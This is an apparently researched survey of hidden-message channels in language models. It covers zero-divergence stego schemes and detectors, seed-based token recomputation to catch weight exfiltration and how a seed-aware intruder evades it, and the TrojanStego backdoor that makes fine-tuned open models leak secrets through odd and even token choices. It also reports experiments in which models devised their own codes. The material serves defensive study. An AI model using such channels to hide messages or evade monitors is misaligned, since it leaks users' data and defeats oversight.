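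The detectors were right 47.7% to 52.6% of the time on range-coded text and 47.6% to 51.8% of the time on SparSamp text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and usually between 47% and 53% of the time with 1,000 test texts. Three human judges, who read 250 stego texts and 250 covers per model, were right 46.6% to 50.6% of the time.

Perplexity didn't help either. For Llama-2-7B, the median was 75.24 with range coding and 74.99 with ordinary sampling. A lower perplexity isn't necessarily safer for a sender. A scheme that always picks likely words produces fluent text, but a warden can notice that it lacks the unlikely words found in ordinary text.

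These scores match the theory's prediction. If the probabilities are identical, no detector can beat guessing on this task, regardless of its size or how many examples it is given. The experiment mainly checks that the software does what the proof assumes. The payload is the only difference between the two groups here, but a real warden may have other evidence to use.

### What zero divergence promises

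A zero-divergence scheme picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it, based on the prompt and the text so far. In practice the random numbers come from a key, so the scheme is guaranteed to be undetectable only to wardens with limited computing time, as in the proofs of Hopper and colleagues. In *STEALTH*, Fleshman (2026) allows the warden to know the model, its exact configuration and how the sender builds the prompts, and even to choose the hidden messages. Without the key, such a warden still can't tell the stego texts from the model's ordinary output.

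The guarantee for individual tokens doesn't cover where a text stops. A model normally ends a text by sampling a special end token, but Discop, Meteor and arithmetic coding stop when they run out of payload. One of the range-coded samples that Yan and Murawaki print ends with "The first thing". Yan and Murawaki had cut the covers to the same length, so those broke off too, and abrupt endings didn't help their detectors. A warden who knows that innocent messages normally finish their sentences could easily test for such endings, but the sender can defeat the test by letting the model continue normally until it samples the end token.

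A more basic limit is that the guarantee compares stego text with the model's output, while a warden compares it with whatever people normally send. Yan and Murawaki express the difference with the total variation distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap:

d(normal traffic, stego text) ≤ d(normal traffic, model output) + d(model output, stego text).

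When the divergence is zero, the last term is zero, and the stego text is exactly as conspicuous as any other text from that model. If a company already has a model write its reports, another report from the same model won't attract attention. On a forum where people write their own posts, a warden who recognises machine writing can single out the sender without finding any trace of a payload. Simmons's warden could likewise single out a prisoner who had always written short, misspelled notes and then began to send polished essays.

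Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security tests among the field's nine open problems. They argue that researchers measure divergence from a model only because nobody knows the true distribution of human text, and that a small divergence doesn't ensure that readers will find a text unremarkable. Most of the 95 papers they reviewed on generative schemes used no human judges.

### Where detectors succeed

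Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported much higher scores in *STLC-KG* (2025), with a detector built on ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English model with about six billion parameters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on tweets, film reviews and news, and used it to write stego texts with arithmetic coding or ADG. The detector classified single texts, which averaged about nine words for tweets and 30 for news. Its accuracy was 77% on tweets and 84% to 86% on news. When the stego texts came from a mixture of schemes, accuracy was 71% on tweets and 80% on news. An older detector that didn't use a large model scored 64% to 66% on texts from a single scheme.

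The detector also looks up words in a database of common-sense knowledge to try to catch statements that make no sense, such as one that has Steve Jobs presenting the iPhone 5, which came out after his death. The lookup raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points over the language model alone.

The innocent examples were texts from the original collections, mostly written by people, while GPT-2 had written all the stego texts. A detector could therefore score well by recognising GPT-2, which also makes factual mistakes when it isn't hiding anything. A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the result. If two sources are equally common, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + d)/2, and d is at most

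√(0.35 · D),

where D is the total divergence in bits. With ADG's divergence of 0.00016 bits per token, a news text of 40 tokens has a total of 0.0064 bits. No detector could then distinguish stego text from ordinary GPT-2 output more than about 52% of the time. To reach 84%, the divergence would have to be more than 200 times larger. Wang and colleagues used their own fine-tuned GPT-2, so the figure for their texts may differ, but probably not by that much. A control group of GPT-2 texts without a payload would have settled the matter.

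The detector is still useful on a platform where few people use language models, because machine writing is itself a clue there. As more people have a model write their posts, a detector of this kind will flag more of these posts by mistake.

Schemes without a security proof can leave weaker but more specific traces. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, roughly tripled the payload of older schemes by choosing tokens by rank instead of exact probability. They tested three detectors on 1,000 stego texts and 1,000 covers from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the detectors couldn't identify the stego texts just by recognizing machine writing. Two detectors scored between 54% and 57% on all three sets of hidden messages, and the third scored about 49%, although the researchers describe the results as no better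 than guessing.

A detector that is right 57% of the time is of little use on a single text, but a warden can combine its results on many texts from the same sender. If its errors were independent and equally common for innocent and stego texts, a majority vote over 101 texts would be right about 92% of the time. Combining results does not help against a zero-divergence scheme unless the software deviates from the theory.

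Rounding is one such departure. Arithmetic coding with limited precision can't produce a model's least likely tokens, because their share of the interval from 0 to 1 is too small to represent. Cao and colleagues built a test on this "missing tail", which according to Fleshman detects both arithmetic coding and Meteor. On Qwen2.5, the tokens that 32-bit arithmetic coding can't produce have a combined probability of 1.7 in a million at each step. A warden who only checked whether any of them appeared would need about 1.8 million tokens before their absence became significant at the 5% level. More sensitive versions of the test may need fewer tokens, but still more than a few emails are likely to contain.

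### When the receiver's computer disagrees

A receiver has to reconstruct the sender's probabilities, and this often fails in practice. One reason is that the message travels as text, which the receiver has to split into tokens again. A model may write "anyone" as the two tokens "any" and "one", while the receiver's program reads it as a single token. From then on, the receiver has the wrong sequence. In the experiments of *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), this ruined about 5% to 10% of 128-bit messages, depending on the model.

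These failures matter to the warden because the fixes can leave traces. Some schemes exclude ambiguous tokens, which changes the probabilities. SyncPool, from 2025, keeps the probabilities intact and always recovers the message, but according to Yan and colleagues its payload drops to zero if the sender uses the whole vocabulary. Many experiments avoid the problem. Jiang and colleagues, for example, passed the tokens directly from the sender's program to the receiver's, which isn't possible when someone posts a message online.

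Rounding causes even more trouble. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result, and different graphics processors, the chips that run language models, use different orders. Fleshman generated texts on one Nvidia processor, the H100, and tried to decode them on another, the A6000. The probabilities differed by a total variation distance of about 1% per token. Arithmetic coding and Discop recovered no messages across the two processors, although they had recovered every message when the receiver repeated the sender's computation on the same processor. Even on the same processor, they recovered at most 1.5% of messages if the receiver computed the probabilities for the whole text at once instead of token by token. These differences also make it harder for a company to check its own servers' output by rerunning the model.

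One remedy is to replace the 16-bit numbers that language models usually run with by more precise ones. Fleshman found that when both sides used 64-bit numbers, arithmetic coding recovered every message across the two processors. But the change in format slightly alters the model's probabilities, and a warden can exploit this by running the model in both formats, computing how likely each of the sender's comments is under each, and adding up the evidence. A single comment provides almost no evidence, but in Fleshman's simulation, which used comments on news articles, the warden could rule out the ordinary format at the 5% significance level once he had enough of them. He would have detected the unusual number format, not the payload, but few innocent people have a reason to run a language model that way.

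The warden can't rely on such side effects for long. Fleshman's own scheme, published in November 2026, tolerates differences between the sender's and receiver's computers. Given enough text, it recovered every test message, even when the sender used the ordinary 16-bit format and the receiver used a different model.

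## 2025 and 2026: channels in the prompt or the sampling step, with trusted weights

A company that runs its own model knows which model wrote a text and what the prompt was, while a warden who sees only the text has to guess. If nobody has tampered with the weights, the company can also rerun the model to find out what it would have written without a payload. This helps against prompts that tell the model to hide something and against tampered sampling software.

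### What models do when asked to hide a message

Models can follow an instruction to hide a message, but not reliably. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Tailor and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash with six hiding rules and short messages such as "media molds us". They collected 400 answers per model and rule, or 7,200 in all. Each model was then given the rule and tried to read the messages in its own answers. Gemini recovered 89% of them, Claude 59% and GPT 53%.

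Like Karpov and colleagues and Zolkowski and colleagues in 2025, Tailor and colleagues measured success by whether the reader recovered the message. This measure can't show whether the writer or the reader caused a failure, so they also wrote a program to search each text for its known message. The program found 168 messages that the models had failed to read. It also found 706 answers that contained the message in a form the rule hadn't specified, 675 of them by Gemini. Under one rule, for example, the models had to convert the message into zeros and ones, but the rule didn't specify how to put these into the text. Gemini often used word lengths, with an even number of letters for 0 and an odd number for 1. Eight words with 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard computer code for "s".

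At one bit per word, the 14 characters of "media molds us" take up 112 words. Range coding hides slightly more in about 22 tokens. The word-length code is also easy to detect for anyone who thinks to check for it. The standard codes for English letters and the space all start with 0, so every eighth word has an even length. If half of all ordinary words have an even length, all 14 of these words would have one by chance in about one text in 16,000. But a warden who doesn't know the pattern has to try many, and if he tried 1,000 equally unlikely ones, about 6% of innocent texts would fit at least one.

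Larger models can invent a code. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to draw 50 images and hide a different short message in each, and left the method to the model. In 33 of the images, Fable used the heights of objects, most often buildings in a night skyline. In one image, it hid "The monster acts on the moonshine module" in the heights of 40 stars, one for each letter or space. Each star could stand for any of 27 characters, so the payload was up to 190 bits.

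A new session of Fable then saw only the finished image, without the drawing code or an agreed scheme. It recovered 39 of the 50 messages, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 (Dellinger, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*). Both models could use Python to analyse the images.

None of these image codes needed a key that only the intended reader had, so they were safe only until someone guessed the method, like the message tattooed on a slave's scalp. OpenAI's older o3-mini had a similar weakness in tests with text. It often didn't use the key it was given, so a reader without the key was at no disadvantage. It also made many simple calculation mistakes when encrypting a message without running code.

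### Reading the prompt and asking another model

The simplest defence against a channel in the prompt is to read the prompt. If a sentence looks suspicious, the defender can delete it and send the same request to the same model many times. The answers form a reference distribution that is a much closer match than researchers could usually get for photographs. Neither check is possible for a customer who can't see the operator's system prompt.

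The defender can also ask another model whether a text contains a message, but the result depends heavily on the model. Tailor and colleagues gave Gemini, GPT and Claude the same 158 texts with messages hidden in the word lengths, nearly all of them written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one, although all three had received the original hiding rule. In a separate test on 72 of Gemini's texts, which used six different patterns, Claude recovered five messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the symbols, while GPT improved from 16 to 30. A model may therefore find nothing only because it is unfamiliar with the code.

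A judge's reading may also be partly a guess. When Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one character of the hidden message, Gemini still returned the original message for 44 of them, reading "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", for example. The reading is not an exact transcript, though this matters little if the defender only wants to know whether there is a message.

All 50 images contained a message, so the results of 39 and 44 out of 50 are not detection rates in the sense of the earlier sections. A model that reports hidden messages in skylines too readily would do well on this test but raise many false alarms on ordinary pictures. The researchers had also told the models to look for a message. Dellinger mentions a user who needed quite leading prompts before Fable and Astra found the message in the stars. A company that wants a model to check its outgoing traffic has to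 ask explicitly about hidden messages, and should first measure how often the model flags innocent texts.

### Recomputing every token

If an intruder has changed the sampling software, the prompt contains nothing suspicious and a judge may see nothing wrong with the text. The zero-divergence schemes described above keep every token's probability unchanged, so checking whether tokens were probable won't reveal them. But a company that runs its own model can check whether each token is the one the original sampling software would have chosen.

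This is possible because the "random" numbers in sampling come from a seed, a starting number from which a program computes all the others. Suppose the seed gives 0.30 for the word after "So long and thanks for". As in the earlier example, any number below 0.44 produces "all". If the server wrote "your" instead, something is wrong, even though "your" is an ordinary continuation. The seed must be fixed before the server answers, because an intruder who could choose it could hide a payload in the choice.

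Rinberg and colleagues propose a system in which a separate server records every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated computer with a trusted copy of the model then checks a random selection of the answers. It reads each prompt and finished answer in one pass to get the model's probabilities at every position, and compares each token with the one that the seed prescribes. Because it uses the text that the server sent, one wrong token doesn't affect the comparison for the rest. Reading an answer this way is typically three to ten times faster than generating it again.

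The comparison is not exact because computers round differently. If the seed gives 0.4399, a tiny change in the probabilities can turn "all" into "the". The servers in these experiments used an equivalent sampling method. The seed gives each token a random bonus, and the software adds it to the model's score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. With this method, rounding can change the choice when two totals are nearly tied.

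In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when they repeated the computation. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three possible tokens. Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to catch providers that serve a cheaper version of a model than they advertise. After about 300 tokens, their method could detect weights stored with four bits per number instead of 16, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

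They also tested detectors that use the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, instead of the seed. A dishonest provider can adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens, until the cheaper model has the same average as the original. These detectors then did little better than guessing, while the comparison with the seed remained accurate. This is because a given seed leaves almost no choice of text, whereas many different texts have the same average surprise.

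This also limits how much an intruder can leak. If the check accepts only one token at some position, that position carries no information, and if it accepts two, it carries at most one bit. For an answer of n tokens, the limit is

log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ Aₙ,

where Aₜ is the number of tokens that the check accepts at position t. As a simplified estimate, Rinberg and colleagues assume two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else. An answer of 1,000 tokens could then leak about 20 bits, whereas range coding hid about 3,570 bits per 1,000 tokens with Llama-2-7B. An intruder who searches for prompts with many near-ties could do somewhat better.

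Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is suspicious if it is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens, and dangerous if it isn't. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits, because there are only eight to choose from. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a dangerous token could carry about 17 bits.

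They tested this on answers to 500 real user prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. If a one-terabyte model's servers send out about a terabyte of text a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any.

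### Adding up evidence from many answers

An intruder can leak weights so slowly that no single answer stands out. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the obvious rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, this rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every innocent series of 250 answers. It missed the attacks because the intruder chose only among high-scoring tokens, which the rule never classes as dangerous. The false alarms came from rounding, which occasionally changed a low-scoring token in an innocent answer.

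Their own method works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each answer, depending on whether the answer contains a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding because the totals weren't close. The stake is multiplied by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if there is such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often innocent answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 1. A mismatch then multiplies the stake by 1.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If 20% of innocent answers contain a mismatch, the average factor is 0.2 · 1.8 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow.

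The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 200. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200, however long he plays. The company can check the stake after every answer for years, and the chance of a false alarm stays within that limit. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If every answer contains a mismatch, the stake in the example passes 200 after ten answers. The real method runs seven of these bets, each with a different definition of a hard-to-explain mismatch, and averages the stakes.

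The experiments covered an intruder who doesn't know the seed and one who does. An intruder who knows the seed can find where two tokens are nearly tied and hide bits only there, so that the mismatches look like rounding. The table shows the results for both. For the intruder who knows the seed, it uses the fastest leak tested. The percentages in the last column are based on 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers each.

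| Model | Mismatched tokens in innocent answers | Seed unknown: bits leaked per token | Seed unknown: median answers until alarm | Seed known: bits leaked per token | Seed known: series detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

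The method raised no false alarms in these tests and caught every intruder who didn't know the seed. But on the two models with the most innocent mismatches, it almost completely failed to detect an intruder who knew the seed. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and a small rounding difference may change which parts they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from that of the software.

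The method's misses are much less serious when an intruder wants to steal weights than when the target is a password or a customer's account number. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. A 128-bit encryption key would take about 4,200 tokens, or roughly 15 answers of average length for Qwen3-30B-A3B in this test.

Like the image detectors, it also depends on a good reference. The estimate of innocent mismatches holds only for the same model, server software and mix of prompts, and changing any of them may require a new calibration. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different type of processor from the one that had produced the text. The extra rounding differences made a small change in temperature hard to detect. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of this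 noise, but only if both sides use the same hardware and program.

### When the weights do the hiding

Recomputing the tokens doesn't expose a channel in the prompt, because the trusted copy receives the same prompt, including the instruction to hide something, and produces the same stego text. The defender can still find the instruction by reading the prompt.

A steganographic model needs no such instruction, because its weights make the tokens depend on the secret. If the bank from the first section downloaded such a model and recomputed its answers, nearly all the tokens would match, because the check only tests whether the text came from these weights. The bank could recompute the answers with the base model instead, but harmless fine-tuning also changes which tokens a model produces. A check sensitive enough to detect weights stored at lower precision within 300 tokens would probably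 flag almost any fine-tuned model.

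## May 2025: a hidden channel trained into the weights

In May 2025, Meier and colleagues showed that openly available models can learn to hide part of their input in their answers. They named the attack TrojanStego after Trojan horse programs, which perform a hidden function alongside their stated one.

The attacker publishes the model on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share weights, and waits for an organisation to run it on private documents. The attacker can then read published reports, or send the organisation a harmless email and read the reply. TrojanStego differs from prompt injection because the attacker never sees or changes a prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker has to hide instructions in the text that a model reads.

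The attacker also has fewer codes to choose from because they can't see the prompt. In the zero-divergence schemes, the receiver recomputes the model's probabilities for every token, which requires the whole prompt. Here the prompt contains the secret the attacker wants to learn. Meier and colleagues first tried a code based on probabilities, but a reader who didn't know the secret decoded it no better than by guessing. They therefore returned to the buckets of Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki, which distort the model's choice of words but let a reader decode the message from the tokens alone.

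### A code of odd and even tokens

Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number. In TrojanStego, even-numbered tokens form the bucket for 0 and odd-numbered tokens the bucket for 1. To send the four bits 0110, the model has to start its answer with an even token, two odd ones and another even one.

In one example from the paper, the secret is "os" and the user asks how to get a berth for a sailboat. One answer begins "A harbor with a" (tokens 32, 57511, 449 and 264), and another begins "I'd be happy" (tokens 40, 4265, 387 and 6380). The two openings share no tokens, but both encode the bits 0110, the first half of the ASCII code for "o".

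The code can also introduce errors into the text. A few words later, the first answer continues "Getting an harbor boat slip". The model wrote the wrong article because the next bit was a 1, and "an" is an odd token while "a" is an even one. The code rules out half the vocabulary at each step, which does little harm where many words would fit but a lot where only one does, as with "Caesar" after "Gaius Julius".

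Each secret in the main experiments was four lowercase letters, written as 32 bits. There are only 26⁴ = 456,976 possible secrets, so each contained about 19 bits of information. The models repeated the 32-bit pattern throughout the answer, which gave the attacker several chances to read it.

### How often the secret came through

Meier and colleagues measured the share of correct bits and the share of answers with all 32 bits correct (exact match). The table gives results for secrets not seen in training. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama and Ministral and used LoRA for Qwen.

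| Model | Correct bits, familiar requests | Exact match, familiar requests | Exact match, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 99.2% | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 96.3% | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 96.0% | 70.0% | 8.8% |

An exact match requires all 32 bits to be correct. If Llama's errors had been independent, its 99.2% bit accuracy would have produced exact matches in about 77% of answers (0.992³²). The actual rate was higher because the errors clustered in some answers.

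Meier and colleagues say in their abstract that the 87% is for held-out prompts, but in their detailed results it is for requests from the training set combined with new secrets. The figure for new requests is 56%. They argue that requests from the training set are the realistic case, since an attacker will know what kind of task the victim uses the model for. But a company's documents will rarely match the attacker's training requests word for word.

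An attacker who obtains several answers containing the same secret can recover it more reliably by taking a majority vote on each bit. With three answers, Ministral's exact-match rate rose from 78% to 97%, and Llama's reached 100%. If the answers were independent, at least two of Ministral's three would be flawless about 88% of the time. Voting can also recover the secret in some of the remaining cases, because the errors often affect different bits.

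These figures vary a good deal with the set-up. Westphal and colleagues rebuilt the scheme for *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* and got exact matches in 17% to 63% of answers, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. They also found that when a reader has to split finished text into tokens again, the bucket switches at 7.3% of token positions for Llama on Wikipedia passages, enough to spoil most 32-bit messages. The bucket almost never switched on everyday requests or for Ministral.

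The biggest simplification is that, in training, the secret always came right after "Key:" at the start of the user's request. Replacing "Key" with "Password" made no difference to Llama, which still got 99.2% of the bits right. But when Meier and colleagues put unrelated text before and after the secret, the share fell to 79% for Llama and 71% for Ministral. They call 79% still high, though at that rate fewer than one answer in 1,000 would have all 32 bits right if errors were independent. The chance of recovering the whole secret would be higher if errors clustered in some answers, or if the attacker had many answers and could vote across them.

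None of these tests required a model to identify which line of a long contract is worth leaking. Meier and colleagues think that flexible positions are feasible but would need more sophisticated training. The marker also matters to a defender who wants to provoke the channel with invented secrets, because they have to be in a form that the model treats as secret. The result for "Password" suggests that the exact label may not matter much, at least for a model like this one.

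### What readers noticed

According to the abstract, the compromised models "can evade human detection", but the paper's study gives this claim limited support. Three annotators read 100 pairs of answers per model and tried to pick the one from the compromised model. Three others read 200 single answers, half of them compromised, and labelled each as compromised or not. All six worked for the research group and had experience in language technology or linguistics. They had instructions to look for unusual word choices, unnatural phrasing and subtle patterns. The table shows the majority verdicts.

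| Model | Pairs judged correctly | Single texts judged correctly | Stego texts caught | Innocent texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 91% | 79% | 61% | 3% |
| Ministral 8B | 86% | 80% | 63% | 3% |
| Qwen 7B | 91% | 84% | 69% | 1% |
| Llama 70B | 90% | 89.5% | 81% | 2% |
| Qwen 72B | 92% | 90% | 83% | 3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The annotators mostly noticed misspellings and odd capital letters. These errors appeared when the best token was in the wrong bucket, and they were especially common in proper names. The two largest models were the easiest to detect from single texts. Meier and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary would help an attacker more than a larger model, because each bucket would be more likely to contain a suitable word.

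They point out that the annotators missed more than a third of the stego texts from the smaller models, despite knowing what might be there. An ordinary user would probably blame a spelling mistake on a mediocre model. That is plausible, but users also read many texts from the same model. If the annotators' rates for Llama 8B hold and the verdicts are independent, a company that flags a model when at least three out of ten answers look odd would catch the compromised model about 99% of the time and wrongly flag the original about 0.3% of the time.

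The real false-alarm rate would probably be higher, because the innocent texts all came from the original models and none came from harmlessly fine-tuned ones, which may also write clumsily. The annotators showed that they could recognise damaged text, but not necessarily a hidden message. The altered models' answers were also visibly shorter. Llama's average fell from 235 tokens to 147 and Ministral's from 176 to 70, though a more careful attacker could avoid this side effect.

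### Losses on benchmarks

People are less likely to use a model that performs badly. The fully fine-tuned Llama 8B lost 11.3 percentage points on both MMLU, a set of exam questions, and BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its scores on GPQA and MuSR stayed about the same. The largest losses were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. Llama fell from 48% to about 29%, Ministral from 59% to about 3%, and Qwen 72B from 86% to about 21%.

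The pattern makes sense because an exact format leaves few tokens to choose from. An attacker can therefore limit the visible damage by advertising the model for a task that allows many wordings, such as writing summaries, and a company that tests only that task may notice little.

Fine-tuning did less damage to later steganographic models. In June 2026, Westphal and colleagues reported average losses of 0.8 to 6.4 points over six benchmarks for five models that hid 32-bit secrets, before any attempt to evade detection. The benchmarks didn't include IFEval, the test on which TrojanStego had done worst, so these models may have had an unmeasured weakness. But a poor score would be weak evidence of steganography, since clumsy fine-tuning can damage a model without teaching it to hide anything.

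### Breaking the channel without finding it

A defender can also disable a channel without knowing whether it exists. Meier and colleagues fine-tuned their compromised models again, this time on ordinary answers. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits had fallen from 96% to 65%, and no answer contained an exact match. After 7,000 examples, the share had fallen to chance level, 50%, for both Llama and Ministral.

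At 65% accuracy per bit, the channel is badly damaged but still carries information. If the same secret appeared in 101 answers and the errors were independent, a majority vote on each bit would recover all 32 bits about 97% of the time. The vote stops helping only when accuracy falls to 50%. The ordinary examples used for the clean-up also came from the same collection of everyday requests as the attacker's. Fine-tuning on contracts or medical notes might remove the channel more slowly from other kinds of answers.

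This treatment doesn't show the company whether the model ever had a hidden channel, because the cleaned model behaves like one that never did. Reports published before the clean-up can still contain readable secrets. A company with 7,000 good examples of its own could often have fine-tuned a trusted base model instead.

Paraphrasing changes the text instead of the model, as the wartime censor did. If an editor replaces a token, the new one is in the wrong bucket about half the time. Inserting a word disrupts the hidden message more because it shifts everything after it. If someone adds a one-token word after "A" in "A harbor with a", the attacker reads that word's bit as the second bit of the secret and reads the remaining bits one place late.

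Light editing may not be enough, however. Because the models repeat the secret, one untouched run of 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, can reveal it. Meier and colleagues measured how well a reader could decode later parts of an answer, but they didn't test paraphrases. For Llama with LoRA, 97.6% of the bits were correct in tokens 33 to 64 and 95.8% in tokens 65 to 96. They conclude that a defender would have to rewrite the text substantially.

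Sampling more randomly does little to disrupt the hidden channel. In experiments by Westphal and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the share of correct bits by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The model had learned to favour the right bucket as a whole, so when it picked a different token, that token usually came from the same bucket.

Paraphrasing does not stop every kind of code, either. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025) studied hidden communication that badly chosen training rewards produced between language models, and found that paraphrasing the messages did not fully prevent it. A code in token numbers is unusually fragile, but one that depended on which facts a text mentions, or in what order, could survive a complete change of wording.

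### Reading a code is harder than detecting one

TrojanStego has no key in the sense of the prisoners' problem. Its only protection is that nobody thinks of odd and even tokens, and whoever does can read the secrets as easily as the attacker. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, which first appeared in January 2026, measures this weakness. Westphal and colleagues define payload recoverability as the accuracy with which a defender without the key can work out what a text contains. They split it into two parts:

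R_bucket = max Acc(h(O), b)

R_secret = max Acc(g(h(O)), S)

O is the sequence of output tokens, b the hidden bits and S the secret. The classifier h guesses the bits from the tokens, and the classifier g guesses the secret from those bits. Acc is the share of correct guesses, and "max" means that the score uses the best available classifiers. If R_bucket is about 50%, the defender does no better than guessing bits at random. The classifiers in the experiments were small neural networks and combinations of decision trees.

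TrojanStego scored 100% on both measures. One classifier learned the odd-even rule from the token numbers, and another learned how groups of eight bits represent letters. A defender who guessed the scheme wouldn't need a classifier. The standard codes for lowercase letters all begin with 011, which determines whether 12 of the first 32 tokens are odd or even. If half of all tokens in ordinary text are odd, an answer with no hidden message would match that pattern by chance about once in 4,096 times.

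Westphal and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that depends on a secret seed. A language model represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where tokens with similar uses tend to lie close together. The seed determines a random cut through this space, and each token's bucket depends on which side of the cut it lies. Knowing the method without the seed doesn't reveal where the cut is. The same classifiers did much worse on both measures. Changing only the way letters become bits had no such effect, because a fixed table of letters is easy to learn once the bits are known.

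The comparison gives the defender a large advantage, because Westphal and colleagues trained the classifiers on outputs labeled with the true hidden bits. A real defender can feed invented secrets to a suspect model but has to guess how it turns them into bits. In a summary for lay readers, Westphal and colleagues call the older scheme easy to detect, which is true for a defender who already suspects the model and thinks to look at token numbers.

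The low scores for the seeded codes, however, only measure how hard the codes were for particular classifiers with limited data, and don't prove that the codes are secure. The cut stays in the same place for every answer, so "harbor" always stands for the same bit. With enough outputs whose bits were known, a defender could draw up a table of the most common words and their bits. Westphal and colleagues say that the search would require many samples, and they mention methods that try to recover the seed.

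They also used a control to test whether the secret could be detected even when it couldn't be read. They scrambled the payload using the secret itself, so that nobody could recover it from the text, even with the seed. In most of the tests, probes trained on the activations still found the secret more easily than in the base model.

A defender who waits for a decoded message before acting will therefore catch only careless attackers. Decoding a message is strong evidence because it shows directly that information got out, but failing to decode one is much weaker evidence that none did. Provos and Honeyman, whose password search also found nothing, could at least argue that some of many users would have chosen weak passwords. That argument doesn't carry over to a steganographic model, because its maker needs only one seed and can pick it at random.

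The bank can protect itself without knowing what leaked, by replacing the fine-tuned model with the base model as soon as it has good reason to suspect a channel. If the suspicion is wrong, the bank loses a useful tool.

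## January 2026: why a change in the output stops being evidence

The bank would naturally look for such a reason in the model's output. Since Cachin and the early perplexity tests, wardens have compared a suspect with a reference and treated a difference as evidence. Westphal and colleagues argue in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that this approach fails for fine-tuned models. People fine-tune a model to change its output, so a model that has learned to summarise contracts differs from its base model even if it hides nothing.

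A threshold could still work if hidden channels caused larger changes than harmless fine-tuning does. Westphal and colleagues try to rule this out with measurements and two theorems. The measurements, combined with other papers on harmless fine-tuning, support their argument better than the theorems do.

### How much the models changed

Westphal and colleagues measured the text of their steganographic models in four ways. Coherence is how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning, and stability is how similar two answers to the same prompt are at different temperatures. Perplexity is how improbable the fine-tuned model's text is under the base model. They computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over 32 tokens and averaged the two directions.

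The fully fine-tuned Ministral models wrote clearly less coherent and less fluent text, probably because they overfit their training examples. The other models stayed near their base models in coherence and stability. Their perplexity and KL divergence rose more, but Westphal and colleagues describe the increases as typical of heavy fine-tuning. They took that typical range from an earlier paper and compared each model with its base, not with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy. They also used only ten prompts per model to test coherence and stability, and 20 for KL divergence.

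*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives an idea of how much harmless fine-tuning changes a model. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the average divergence from the base model was 3.06 to 5.14 per token (presumably in nats) on three sets of exam and general-knowledge questions.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, usually changes much less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it tends to reach solutions close to the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), one form of reinforcement learning left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions, and another at more than 98%. Harmless changes therefore range from almost nothing to several nats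 per token, and a bank that doesn't know how the publisher trained a model can't tell where in that range to expect it.

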